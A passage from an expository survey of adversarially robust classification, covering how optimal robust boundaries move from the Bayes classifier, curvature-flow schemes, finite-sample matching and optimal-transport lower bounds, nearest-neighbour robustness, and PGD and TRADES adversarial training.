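If the classes had equal shares, ln 3 would become ln 1 = 0 and the boundary would stay at 2 for every r below 2. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) show that the same contrast holds for Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions. When two classes have equal shares and the same spread, the Bayes classifier also minimizes the adversarial risk under Euclidean attacks. When the shares are unequal, no classifier minimizes both the standard and the adversarial risk, even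 with unlimited data and computation. They attribute this to the larger class having more weight in the band that the adversary can exploit, so the optimal boundary has to move away from that class.

Even when the classes are equally common, the best boundary can move if their distributions have different shapes. In one such example from García Trillos and Murray, class 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while class 0 has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. Both endpoints move outwards as r grows because the total density falls in that direction. At r = 0.5, the balance conditions give endpoints of −3.92 and 1.68.

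### When following the path gives the global optimum

The balance condition is necessary but not sufficient for a global optimum, since a set can satisfy it and still have a higher risk than some quite different set. García Trillos and Murray prove that, for every r up to some r₀ > 0, the path from the Bayes classifier consists of global optima if three assumptions hold: the densities have continuous derivatives, w₁ρ₁ and w₀ρ₀ cross at only finitely many points where they are positive, and their slopes differ at each crossing. Mixtures of finitely many Gaussians satisfy these assumptions for almost every choice of means and variances.

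The argument from the stripes example gives the lower bound for all classifiers that the proof requires. If a class-1 point and a class-0 point lie within 2r of each other, the adversary can move both to the midpoint, so every classifier fails on at least one of them. If a mass m of class-1 points can be matched in this way with an equal mass of class-0 points, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least m. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, and also Pydi and Jog, had shown that when the classes have equal shares, the largest such m equals the lowest adversarial risk. García Trillos and Murray extend this result to unequal shares.

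To certify a set, one therefore looks for a matching whose mass equals the set's adversarial risk. Near a right endpoint b, the vulnerable points are the class-1 points to the right of b − r and the class-0 points to the left of b + r. Each needs a partner of its own from the other class:

1. Match the class-1 points to the right of b − r, in order, with the class-0 points to the right of b + r. The first pair is exactly 2r apart.
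2. The balance condition makes the two densities equal at this first pair. Further right, the slope assumption makes class 0 the denser one, so the same mass takes up less room on the class-0 side and the gap between partners shrinks.
3. Once the gap has closed, match each remaining class-1 point with class-0 mass at its own location.
4. Do the same in mirror image for the class-0 points to the left of b + r, whose partners are class-1 points to the left of b − r.

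Every vulnerable point now has a partner at most 2r away, and the mass of the matching equals the adversarial risk, so no other classifier can have a lower risk.

The theorem does not specify how large r₀ is, and in general the path cannot continue indefinitely. The differential equations move endpoints but never create or delete an interval. However, any interval of A shorter than 2r contains no r-ball, so an opening deletes it without raising the adversarial risk. The best classifier may drop the interval well before r grows that large. García Trillos and Murray expect problems when the matchings around neighbouring endpoints run into each other, and suggest using such matchings to detect numerically when the optimum changes structure.

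Dobriban and colleagues found jumps of this kind with three Gaussian classes that have means −μ, 0 and μ and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The Bayes classifier gives the middle class an interval around 0, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower adversarial risk, because it has one boundary for the adversary to exploit instead of two. With μ = 2, the best classifiers with and without the middle interval have equal risk just above r = 0.35, where the interval is still about 1.76 wide. If r increases slightly more, removing the whole interval is better. No differential equation that starts from the Bayes classifier can follow such a jump.

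### Density and curvature

In two or more dimensions the boundary is a curve or surface, and its shape matters as well as the density. Slightly pushing out a patch that bulges outwards, like part of a sphere, makes class-0 points vulnerable on a parallel surface r further out, which has a larger area than the patch. It also makes class-1 points safe on a parallel surface r further in, which has a smaller area. Even if the two densities are equal, more points become vulnerable than safe, so an optimal bulge must lie further in.

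For the Euclidean norm, García Trillos and Murray turn this into the condition

w₁ρ₁(x − rν) · ∏|1 − rκᵢ| = w₀ρ₀(x + rν) · ∏|1 + rκᵢ|.

Here ν is the unit vector pointing out of A at the boundary point x, and κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} are the principal curvatures, which all equal 1/R on a sphere of radius R. The two products are the factors by which the inner and outer surfaces shrink and grow. Differentiating at r = 0 gives the outward speed at which the boundary leaves the Bayes classifier:

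v = − [∇ρ·ν + ρ(κ₁ + … + κ_{d−1})] / [(w₀∇ρ₀ − w₁∇ρ₁)·ν].

In the numerator, the density term ∇ρ·ν moves the boundary towards sparser data, as on the line. The curvature term flattens bulges and fills dents, and is larger where there is more data. The denominator measures how sharply the more likely label changes across the boundary. Where the change is sharp, even a small shift mislabels many points, so the boundary barely moves.

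One of their examples isolates curvature. The inputs are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius 1, and a point at distance s from the centre belongs to class 0 with probability s. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 to the ball of radius ½. The density is flat, so only curvature acts, and the radius of the decision set begins to shrink at speed d − 1. In two dimensions the condition has an explicit solution:

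R = ¼ [1 + √(1 − 8r − 16r²)].

At r = 0.05 the best disc has a radius of about 0.44. From about r = 0.089 the classifier "always 0", with a risk of ⅓, is better than any disc the formula gives, although the disc still has a radius of 0.35 at that point. From there until the formula ends at r = 0.104, the disc it gives is only locally the best. In ten dimensions the boundary's initial speed is nine, and the boundary moves the same distance at a much smaller r.

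The solution to a simpler problem, minimizing ordinary risk plus r times the length or area of the boundary, weighted by the density ρ, leaves the Bayes classifier at the same initial speed v. A weak adversary thus initially has the same effect as this penalty, and the nonlocal perimeter extends the correspondence to every radius. García Trillos and Murray illustrate the motion in the plane with two classes, each a mixture of two Gaussians, arranged to make the Bayes boundary S-shaped. They use a modified version of the Merriman–Bence–Osher scheme, which repeatedly blurs a set and thresholds the result. The boundary moves almost as it would under curvature alone, because the density has only a modest slope there.

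Their guarantee of global optimality is weaker here than in one dimension, because it assumes that the full equation for the moving boundary has a smooth solution for a range of radii starting at 0. They suspect that such a solution exists but do not prove it. They also assume that the densities are twice differentiable and that the denominator stays above some positive constant along the Bayes boundary. Under these assumptions, they apply the matching argument along each line perpendicular to the boundary. The full equation is harder to solve than the formula for v because at r > 0 it involves the rates at which the normals and curvatures change. Those terms are multiplied by r, so they vanish at r = 0 and do not appear in the formula for v.

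The Bayes boundary, which is the starting point at radius zero, can have a corner even when the class densities are smooth. For example, if four equal Gaussians are centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for class 1 and at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for class 0, the two class densities are equal on both coordinate axes. The axes cross at the origin, so the Bayes boundary has a corner there and the denominator of v is zero.

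### A scheme that converges to curvature flow

Mean curvature flow is the motion in which each boundary point moves at a speed equal to the curvature, so that the boundary shortens as fast as possible. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, obtain a weighted version of it from a sequence of optimization problems, without assuming that the optimal robust classifiers move smoothly. Their scheme starts with the Bayes classifier A₀ and chooses each new set Aₖ₊₁ as the set A that minimizes

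(1/r) ∫ dist(x, ∂Aₖ) dP + Perᵣ(A),

where the integral covers the points at which A and Aₖ give different labels, and Perᵣ is the nonlocal perimeter. Changing a label therefore costs more the further the point is from the current boundary.

Ordinary adversarial training has no distance factor, but a rough calculation shows why this scheme needs one. Moving a stretch of boundary by s adds a penalty of about ρs²/(2r) per unit of length, since the average distance of the relabelled points is s/2. The move also reduces the perimeter by an amount proportional to s and to the curvature. The sum of the penalty and the perimeter is smallest when s is about r times the curvature, so every step moves the boundary a little. Without the distance factor, the penalty would be about ρs/r, which exceeds the reduction in perimeter when r is small, so a smooth boundary would never move.

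The minimizing set may not be unique, so Bungert and colleagues compute it through a convex problem. They take the signed distance to the current boundary, positive inside Aₖ and negative outside, and look for the function w that minimizes

(1/(2r)) ∫ (w − signed distance)² dP + TVᵣ(w).

TVᵣ is the total variation from the convex relaxation. The squared term makes the solution unique, and the set where w > 0 is the next classifier.

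Now let r shrink to zero while the number of steps grows, so that t = kr stays fixed. Bungert and colleagues prove that the sets converge to a boundary moving inwards at the speed

H − ∇log ρ·n,

where H is the sum of the principal curvatures and n is the unit vector pointing into A. The same two forces appear as before. The theorem covers a bounded convex domain on which the densities are continuously differentiable and ρ stays between positive bounds, and a Bayes classifier with a twice differentiable boundary that does not touch the edge of the domain. It holds until the first singularity, for instance when a region vanishes, a thin neck pinches off or the boundary reaches the edge. To continue beyond that, the researchers would need more regularity of w, such as a bound on its slope, which they could not prove.

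The time t counts steps and is not the perturbation radius. One can think of it as the total budget of an adversary who moves the data by r at a time and may respond to each revised classifier. More importantly, the limiting speed lacks the denominator of v, because the scheme uses the true labels only to find A₀ and then compares each set only with its predecessor. Under uniform density in the plane, a disc of radius ½ disappears at t = ⅛ even if nearly all the points inside it belong to class 1. The scheme rigorously confirms that repeated adversarial regularization shortens the boundary. However, its sets are not the optimal robust classifiers for a growing radius, and a user would have to decide when to stop.

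Finding the distance to the boundary also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Bungert and colleagues suggest replacing this distance with the output of a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change to a data point that alters its label.

### How far the optimum strays from the Bayes boundary

The flow equations give the boundary's direction and speed, but no unconditional guarantee in higher dimensions. Other work studies only how far the optimal set Aᵣ can be from the Bayes set A₀, measured by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the other set. Earlier convergence results controlled only the volume of the region where the two sets differ, which can be tiny even if Aᵣ has a thin spike or a small island far from A₀.

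Morris and Murray (2024) proved the first rate in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. Within any bounded region, the distance is at most of order r^(1/(d+2)) as r tends to 0. They assume continuous, bounded densities and a non-degenerate boundary. Non-degenerate means that the difference w₀ρ₀ − w₁ρ₁ is continuously differentiable and that its slope is bounded away from zero where the difference is zero. The rate rules out distant islands at small radii, but the bound is very weak in high dimensions. With d = 784, a radius of one millionth gives r^(1/786) ≈ 0.98. Morris and Murray attributed the poor exponent to crude volume estimates, which their proof repeats d times, and expected the true order to be r.

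In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) removed the dimension from the exponent. The distance is at most of order √r if the Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz, which permits corners but not infinitely sharp cusps. For Euclidean attacks, it is at most of order r if the boundary is C^(1,1), so that its normal direction changes at a bounded rate. Both results extend to other norms with a suitable definition of smoothness. For the maximum norm, some shapes with flat sides and corners, such as a cube, count as smooth.

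The proof is based on how removing a ball from Aᵣ changes the risk. Suppose Aᵣ contains an r-ball whose centre lies at distance D outside A₀, and that a ball of radius s + r is removed from Aᵣ near that centre. Class-0 points within s of the removed ball's centre become safe, while class-1 points up to s + 2r away may become unsafe. The ball of radius s + 2r has (1 + 2r/s)ᵈ times the volume of the ball of radius s, a relative increase of about 2dr/s. But class 0 is more common in this region, by an amount roughly proportional to D. Removing the ball therefore lowers the risk when D is larger than some constant times dr/s, so D cannot be that large if Aᵣ is optimal.

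The bound on D depends on how large s can be. Near a corner, the ball has to fit between the far point and A₀, so s is about D/2. The inequality then limits D² to the order of dr, so D is at most of the order of √(dr). Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits however small D is, so D is at most of the order of dr.

Morris and colleagues also sketch a shorter proof of the smooth case that applies the curvature condition at the point of Aᵣ furthest from A₀. That proof assumes that Aᵣ has a smooth boundary, which nobody has proved in general. The argument with the removed ball assumes regularity only of A₀. Even without that regularity, it shows that Aᵣ lies between A₀ shrunk by a multiple of √r and A₀ enlarged by a multiple of √r.

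Two examples suggest that the rates cannot improve. In the first, A₀ is a wedge with a right-angled tip. Rounding off the tip with a circle of radius s shortens the boundary by about 0.43s, which lowers the adversarial risk by about 0.43rs. It also mislabels an area of order s² in which the two class densities differ by an amount of order s, which raises the risk by an amount of order s³. The two effects balance when s is of order √r. In the second example, A₀ is a disc, and the same comparison gives a shift of order r, as in the explicit solution above. These calculations are heuristic because they replace the adversarial risk with ordinary risk plus a length penalty and compare only sets of one shape.

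Moving the boundary a small distance D from the Bayes boundary adds only about D² to the ordinary risk, because the two class densities are equal at the Bayes boundary and their difference grows in proportion to the distance from it. When the boundary is smooth, this increase is of order r², where r is the perturbation radius. Accuracy can fall much more when the classifier has to come from a restricted class, such as linear classifiers.

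All this assumes that the distribution is known. With n random samples, Morris and colleagues define the empirical optimum as the labelling of the sample points with the lowest adversarial risk on the sample. They prove that it satisfies the same bounds with high probability if n is large enough. Up to logarithms and constants, the order-√r bound requires n to be at least r^(−3d/2), and the order-r bound requires slightly more than r^(−2d). The second requirement means having a sample in practically every ball of radius r². They would have liked to need only one in every ball of radius r, or about r^(−d) samples, and they attribute the difference to the averaging argument in the proof. ChatGPT produced the first proof of a lemma that extends this theorem to norms such as the maximum norm.

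With r = 0.1 and ten coordinates, the two requirements are about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ samples, and even the hoped-for number is 10¹⁰. For MNIST's 784 pixels, all three numbers are far larger than any possible data set. The finite-sample theorem also assumes that both classes have a density above some positive constant throughout the domain, so that every input could belong to either class. This assumption fits handwritten digits poorly, because few of them are ambiguous.

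## Exact solutions on finite samples

If the data are n labelled points, each with probability 1/n, one can compute the lowest adversarial risk from a graph. For two classes, an algorithm can do this exactly in polynomial time, however many dimensions the inputs have.

### Conflicts between data points

We join two points with different labels by an edge if their r-balls meet, which happens when the points are at most 2r apart. As in the previous section, every classifier fails under attack on at least one point of each such pair, so the points where it fails form a vertex cover, a set that contains at least one end of every edge.

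Conversely, if the points in any vertex cover are removed, the balls around remaining points with opposite labels do not intersect. A classifier can therefore give each remaining ball the label of its centre and fail only on points in the cover. The lowest adversarial risk on the sample is thus the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by n.

Finding a smallest cover is NP-hard in general graphs, but with two classes every edge joins a class-1 point to a class-0 point. A matching is a set of edges, no two of which share an endpoint. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the smallest cover in such a two-class graph has as many points as the largest matching has edges.

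Suppose class 1 has points at 0, 1 and 2, class 0 has points at 2.5, 3.5 and 6, and r = 0.8. Points of opposite label conflict if they are at most 1.6 apart, which gives three edges: 1–2.5, 2–2.5 and 2–3.5. The edges 1–2.5 and 2–3.5 form a matching, so every classifier fails on at least two points, and the lowest adversarial risk is 2/6. A boundary at 2.25 attains it and makes no ordinary error. But there are three smallest covers, and each leads to a different boundary halfway between the closest remaining points:

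| Points given up | Boundary | Ordinary errors | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Minimizing only the adversarial risk does not favor the middle row. The standard way to turn a matching into a cover starts from the unmatched points of one class and follows edges alternately outside and inside the matching. Here it returns the first or last row, depending on the starting class. To account for ordinary risk as well, the algorithm needs a tie-breaking rule.

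### Adversarial pruning

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) turned this calculation into a learning method called adversarial pruning in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. The method deletes a smallest cover and trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining points. They find the cover with the Hopcroft–Karp matching algorithm, which takes time of order m√n for n points and m conflicts, or about n^1.5 if m grows in proportion to n, as it may when r is small.

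The method suits classifiers that label an input using nearby training points. The simplest is k-nearest neighbours, which assigns the majority label of the k closest training points. With k = 1, pruning attains the lowest adversarial risk on the sample. Kept points of different classes are more than 2r apart, so if the adversary moves a kept point by at most r, it is still more than r from every kept point of the other class. Its nearest neighbour therefore has the right label.

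Pruning matters most when stray labels create small, isolated regions. If the example also had a class-0 point at 0.5, 1-nearest neighbour without pruning would create an isolated class-0 region from 0.25 to 0.75, and under attack the classifier would fail on five of the seven points. With pruning, it would fail on three, the fewest possible.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues also developed an exact attack. For 1-nearest neighbour, each training point has a cell, the polyhedron of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. For every cell with a different label, the attack solves a convex problem to find the point closest to the input, then picks the nearest of these points. Its distance from the input is the exact radius within which the label cannot change, so the attack also provides a certificate. For larger k, the number of cells grows roughly as nᵏ, so they searched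 only 50 cells near the input.

On nine two-class data sets, pruning increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69 for 1-nearest neighbour. Adding adversarial examples to the training data reduced this distance on eight of the nine. For decision trees, pruning increased the distance on every data set, but a method designed for trees did better on some. These averages include only test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so they do not reflect any accuracy lost through pruning. The researchers first compressed the image data to 25 dimensions because nearest-neighbour methods usually work best in low dimensions.

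### What nearest neighbours converge to

Without pruning, nearest neighbours can be accurate but extremely fragile. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved that for any fixed k, the distance to the decision boundary from an input where both labels have positive probability tends to zero as the sample grows, if the inputs have a density and the label probabilities vary continuously. For example, if each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the input, the ordinary risk of 1-nearest neighbour tends to 18%, while its adversarial risk tends to 100% at every positive radius.

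Averaging over more neighbours removes the islands. Wang and colleagues proved that if k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), the robustness of nearest neighbours approaches that of the Bayes classifier. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this expression is about 23,000, nearly four times the number of examples of each digit. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, later obtained a related guarantee for any k that grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. They also showed that growth of order log n is not enough. Roughly, the threshold is log n because the probability that k neighbours have a misleading majority falls exponentially in k, while the number of neighbourhoods an adversary can choose from grows only as a power of n.

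Their guarantee does not use a fixed radius. The limiting classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data can occur, and gives every other point the label of the nearest point where data can occur. It is as accurate as the Bayes classifier, and inputs farther from the other class have larger regions around them where the predicted label stays the same. In the six-point example, the point at 6 is 3.75 from the boundary at 2.25, but with a fixed radius of 0.8, distance beyond 0.8 does not improve the robustness score.

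At a fixed radius, however, the Bayes classifier can be the wrong target, as the stripes example showed. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) therefore require the learner's adversarial risk to fall to at most Lᵣ plus an arbitrarily small error as the sample grows. If the classes are exactly 2r apart, no finite sample can locate the boundary precisely, so they measure the learner's risk at a radius slightly below r. If the classes are more than 2r apart, nearest neighbours meet this requirement even with k = 1.

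Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a majority vote in each, can fail even then. Suppose the classes are equally common, with class 1 uniform between 0 and ¼ and class 0 uniform between ½ and 1. The cell from ¼ to ½ never contains any data, so the histogram gives it a default label. If the default is 0, an adversary with r = 0.1 can cause every class-1 point above 0.15 to be misclassified, so the adversarial risk stays at 20% however large the sample is.

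For distributions whose classes overlap, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by nearest neighbours meets the requirement if k/n tends to zero. Wang and colleagues had earlier avoided plain pruning because the largest separated subset can be unstable even in large samples. Their method finds the points whose labels agree with a confident local majority, then keeps the largest separated subset that contains them. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem does not need a stable subset because it concerns the risk, not the position of the boundary.

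These are limit theorems and give no bound on how large n must be. In a test on two interlocking half-moons in the plane, 1-nearest neighbour approached 100% robust accuracy on clean data and, with pruning, about 80% on noisy data. Histograms reached about 50% and 70% in the same two settings.

### Matching as optimal transport

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, stated the matching result of the previous section as a problem of optimal transport, which means pairing the mass of one distribution with that of another at the lowest average cost. Here a pair costs 0 if the r-balls around its two points meet, and 1 otherwise. If the classes have equal shares and C is the lowest average cost, then

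Lᵣ = (1 − C)/2.

In the six-point example, two of the three pairs are free, so C = 1/3 and Lᵣ = 1/3, as before.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance by finding a pairing and a classifier that give the same risk. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and the adversary has a maximum-norm radius r, the best attack shifts each coordinate towards the other class by r, or by |μᵢ| if that is smaller. The best classifier is linear.

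For example, let μ have one coordinate of 1 and a hundred coordinates of 0.1. The Bayes classifier uses all of them and errs 7.9% of the time without an adversary. At r = 0.1, the adversary can erase the signal in the hundred weak coordinates. The optimal robust classifier gives them zero weight and has an adversarial risk of 18.4%, compared with 26.2% for the Bayes classifier.

### Three or more classes

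With three classes, knowing which pairs of points conflict is no longer enough. Suppose one point of each class lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle of side 1, with Euclidean distance. Every two balls of radius r around these points meet at both r = 0.55 and r = 0.6, so the conflict graph is the same triangle, but all three balls share a point only at r = 0.6.

The difference matters for probabilistic classifiers, which draw a label at random with probabilities that depend on the input. At r = 0.55, such a classifier can give both labels probability ½ wherever two balls overlap. Every data point then gets the right label at least half the time, so the risk is ½. At r = 0.6, the adversary can move all three points to one place, where the three label probabilities sum to 1, so the risk is at least ⅔. A deterministic classifier has a risk of ⅔ in both cases. Finding the best deterministic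 classifier is NP-hard for three or more classes, although Yang and colleagues point to a greedy method that deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim turned the probabilistic problem into a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, solves it for finite samples. Call a set of points from different classes a configuration if some ball of radius r contains them all. A single point also counts. The program gives each configuration c a weight γ(c) ≥ 0:

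minimize Σ γ(c), where for each data point the weights of all configurations containing it sum to 1/n.

The lowest adversarial risk is 1 minus the minimum. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can move all members of a configuration to the same place. The label probabilities there sum to 1, so the classifier gets at most γ(c) of the configuration's mass right. In the triangle at r = 0.55, the best weights are 1/6 for each pair, and the risk is 1 − ½ = ½. At r = 0.6, the triple gets weight ⅓ and the risk is ⅔. Mathematicians call such problems multi-marginal optimal transport because they couple more than two distributions.

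The number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of classes. Ten classes of 100 points each can have more than 10²⁰. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) leaves out configurations that involve many classes, which makes the computation feasible on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Leaving out configurations can only lower the computed risk, so the result is still a valid lower bound, but Penka notes that it can be much too low when many classes overlap.

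Penka's alternative relies on the fact that some optimal solution gives positive weight to at most n configurations, regardless of the number of classes. The method, genetic column generation, builds up a list of useful configurations:

1. Start with the n single points.
2. Solve the linear program using only the configurations on the list.
3. Pick a configuration with positive weight, and add a point from another class or exchange one of its points.
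4. If a ball of radius r contains the new set, put it on the list. After a batch of such attempts, return to step 2.

The computed risk never falls during this process and is always a valid lower bound, but the search can stall before it reaches the optimum. Penka compared the genetic search with an exhaustive search on 1,000 points from ten overlapping Gaussian classes in the plane. At the largest radius there were almost 10 million configurations. The genetic search ran for at most 300 seconds and came within 1% of the exact risk at every radius. It also came within 1% on 3,000 images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, up to a Euclidean radius of 5.4. At that radius the exhaustive search took about 45 minutes. At larger radii Penka had no exact risk to compare against, and the genetic search did not converge.

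A variant replaces the fixed radius with a penalty proportional to the squared distance that the adversary moves each point. Solving the linear program then also gives a dual value for each data point. A new configuration can improve the result only if the dual values of its points add up to more than its coefficient in the objective, which makes the search more selective. On the CIFAR-100 images, the variant converged in less than 400 seconds for weak and moderate attacks, but not for strong ones. Its risks are not directly comparable with those at a fixed radius because it solves a different problem.

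### Bounds for image data

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the exact two-class bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using 2,000 training images per class. Under maximum-norm attacks, the bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until r = 0.5, where an adversary can turn any image into uniform grey and the risk jumps to ½. For CIFAR-10 it was zero up to r = 0.2, while the defences of the time had managed at most r = 0.1. Overlap between the classes in the sample therefore cannot explain why networks failed at these radii.

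Under Euclidean attacks, the bounds became positive at smaller perturbations relative to the size of the image. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bounds with the losses of networks trained by the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues. The losses were above the bounds, and the gap widened as r grew. Training stopped converging above r = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack could have found more errors.

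The optimal adversarial risk on a sample can be zero even when no classifier can achieve zero risk on the distribution. For any fixed classifier, the adversarial risk on a random sample equals the true adversarial risk on average. But the sample optimum uses the best classifier for that particular sample, so on average it is at most Lᵣ and often far below it. For example, if 4,000 points are drawn uniformly from the 784-dimensional unit cube and labeled by coin flips, the closest points with opposite labels are typically about 10 apart in Euclidean distance. The sample optimum is therefore zero up to r ≈ 5, although every classifier has a true risk of at least ½ even without an adversary.

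*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also derives bounds from a transport cost, and it raises the same concern about its bounds for classes 3 and 5 of four image datasets. The paper also replaces each data point with a small Gaussian cloud. This makes the classes overlap and allows positive bounds at radii where the original sample gives zero, but the bounds depend on the chosen cloud width.

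### From the sample to new inputs

Optimality on the sample determines a classifier's labels only in the balls around the kept points, and new inputs may fall outside them. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies this problem for classes that lie on separate k-dimensional surfaces in d-dimensional space. An adversary can start from any point on a surface, so a robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius r around each surface.

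Balls around the samples cover very little of such a tube when d is much larger than k. For a two-dimensional flat square sheet with sides of length 10r, matching the tube's volume takes 48 balls of radius r in three dimensions and about 12,500 in 784 dimensions. This is because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies far from its centre, and near its edge the ball covers only a small patch of the sheet.

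The nearest-neighbour classifier does better because it assigns a label everywhere. Suppose the surfaces of different classes are at least 2ρ apart, and every point of a surface is within δ of a sample from its own class. A point in the tube is within r + δ of a sample with the right label and at least 2ρ − r from every other class, so the classifier is right throughout the tube if δ < 2(ρ − r). A learner guaranteed to be right only within ρ of each sample needs δ ≤ ρ − r, so its samples must be twice as dense in every direction along the surface.

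For two parallel flat sheets and Euclidean distance, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the ball-based learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples as nearest neighbours, a factor of 32 when k = 10. They use this learner to model adversarial training, but the model is pessimistic because a trained network may also classify points outside the balls correctly. The number of samples that nearest neighbours needs still grows exponentially with k, though not with d.

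The MNIST experiment in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* is weaker evidence. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.5, nearest neighbours had 78% accuracy on perturbed images, while an adversarially trained network had 0% on the same images. But at this radius an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier that outputs a definite label can have a true robust accuracy above about 11%, the share of the most common digit. The 78% therefore reflects the weakness of the attack, which the researchers had not designed for nearest neighbours.

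## Adversarial training of neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary depends on millions of parameters, so the matching methods of the previous section cannot place it directly. Adversarial training instead uses gradients to search for a damaging perturbation of each training image, then to adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step search in 2014. A multi-step version by Mądry and colleagues became the standard.

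### One training step

Take a batch of images x with labels y and a maximum-norm radius r. One step of training has three parts:

1. Random start: add a random number between −r and r to every pixel.
2. Search: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result so that no pixel is more than r from its original value. Repeat this K times.
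3. Weight update: compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image with respect to the parameters θ, and move θ a small step downhill.

One step of the search is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓ Loss(θ, xᵗ, y) ),

where Π is the clipping, or projection, back into the ball around x. The name of the search is projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it climbs. It uses only the signs of the gradient because the maximum norm lets every pixel move by the full α, whatever the others do. If the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, moving all pixels by α raises it fastest.

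Mądry and colleagues used r = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and r = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, still train with r = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, but take ten steps. Eight steps of this size can move a pixel across its whole permitted interval, so ten are enough to reach any corner of the ball from any starting point. One random start per image is enough in training because the image gets a new start each time it is used.

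The main practical objection to PGD training is the extra computation. With ten steps, it computes eleven gradients per batch, whereas ordinary training computes one. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. PGD training took 6,954 seconds, and training with a one-step search took 1,996.

The weight update treats the perturbed image as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the search finds an exact maximum and the loss is continuously differentiable. At a maximum, a small shift of the perturbation does not change the loss to first order, so only the direct effect of θ matters. The search is approximate and ReLU units give the loss kinks, so neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss on perturbed images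 still fell steadily during training.

They also found that the network has to be large. A small network that could learn MNIST from clean images predicted the same digit for every input when they trained it against PGD. An adversary can't change the prediction of a constant classifier, so training can settle on one when the network is too small to fit a decision boundary around the balls of allowed perturbations.

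### TRADES

PGD training minimizes a single loss, on the perturbed image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues split the loss in two in their method, TRADES, following their split of adversarial risk into ordinary errors and errors near the boundary. For two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the sign of a score f(x) be the predicted label. TRADES minimizes

E[ φ(y·f(x)) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ],

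where φ is a decreasing surrogate loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. The first term penalizes wrong labels on clean images. In the second, f(x)·f(x′) is negative when x′ gets a different label from x, and the loss is then at least 1. The second term is therefore an upper bound on boundary volume, and the two terms together are an upper bound on adversarial risk. A smaller λ makes changes of label more expensive. With more than two classes, the second term compares the network's predicted probabilities at x and x′.

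The second term of the TRADES loss does not include the true label. When the network mislabels a clean image, PGD training pushes predictions throughout the ball around it towards the true label, while the second term of TRADES only encourages the network to predict the same label throughout the ball, and the first term corrects that label.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proved a bound on Rᵣ − L, the excess of the adversarial risk over the Bayes risk, in terms of these two losses. They also showed that no better bound of this kind holds for all distributions, because the bound is almost an equality for some distribution and classifier. But if the classes overlap under attack, as in the stripes example, no classifier has an adversarial risk close to L, and we cannot tell from the bound how far a trained network is from the attainable optimum Lᵣ.

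In 2019 TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, against at most 47% for the earlier defences cited in its paper. Its advantage was smaller in a later comparison. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the same network with several methods and tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. TRADES had about one point more robust accuracy than PGD training (54.3% against 53.2%) but almost three points less clean accuracy (82.9% against 85.7%).

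### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

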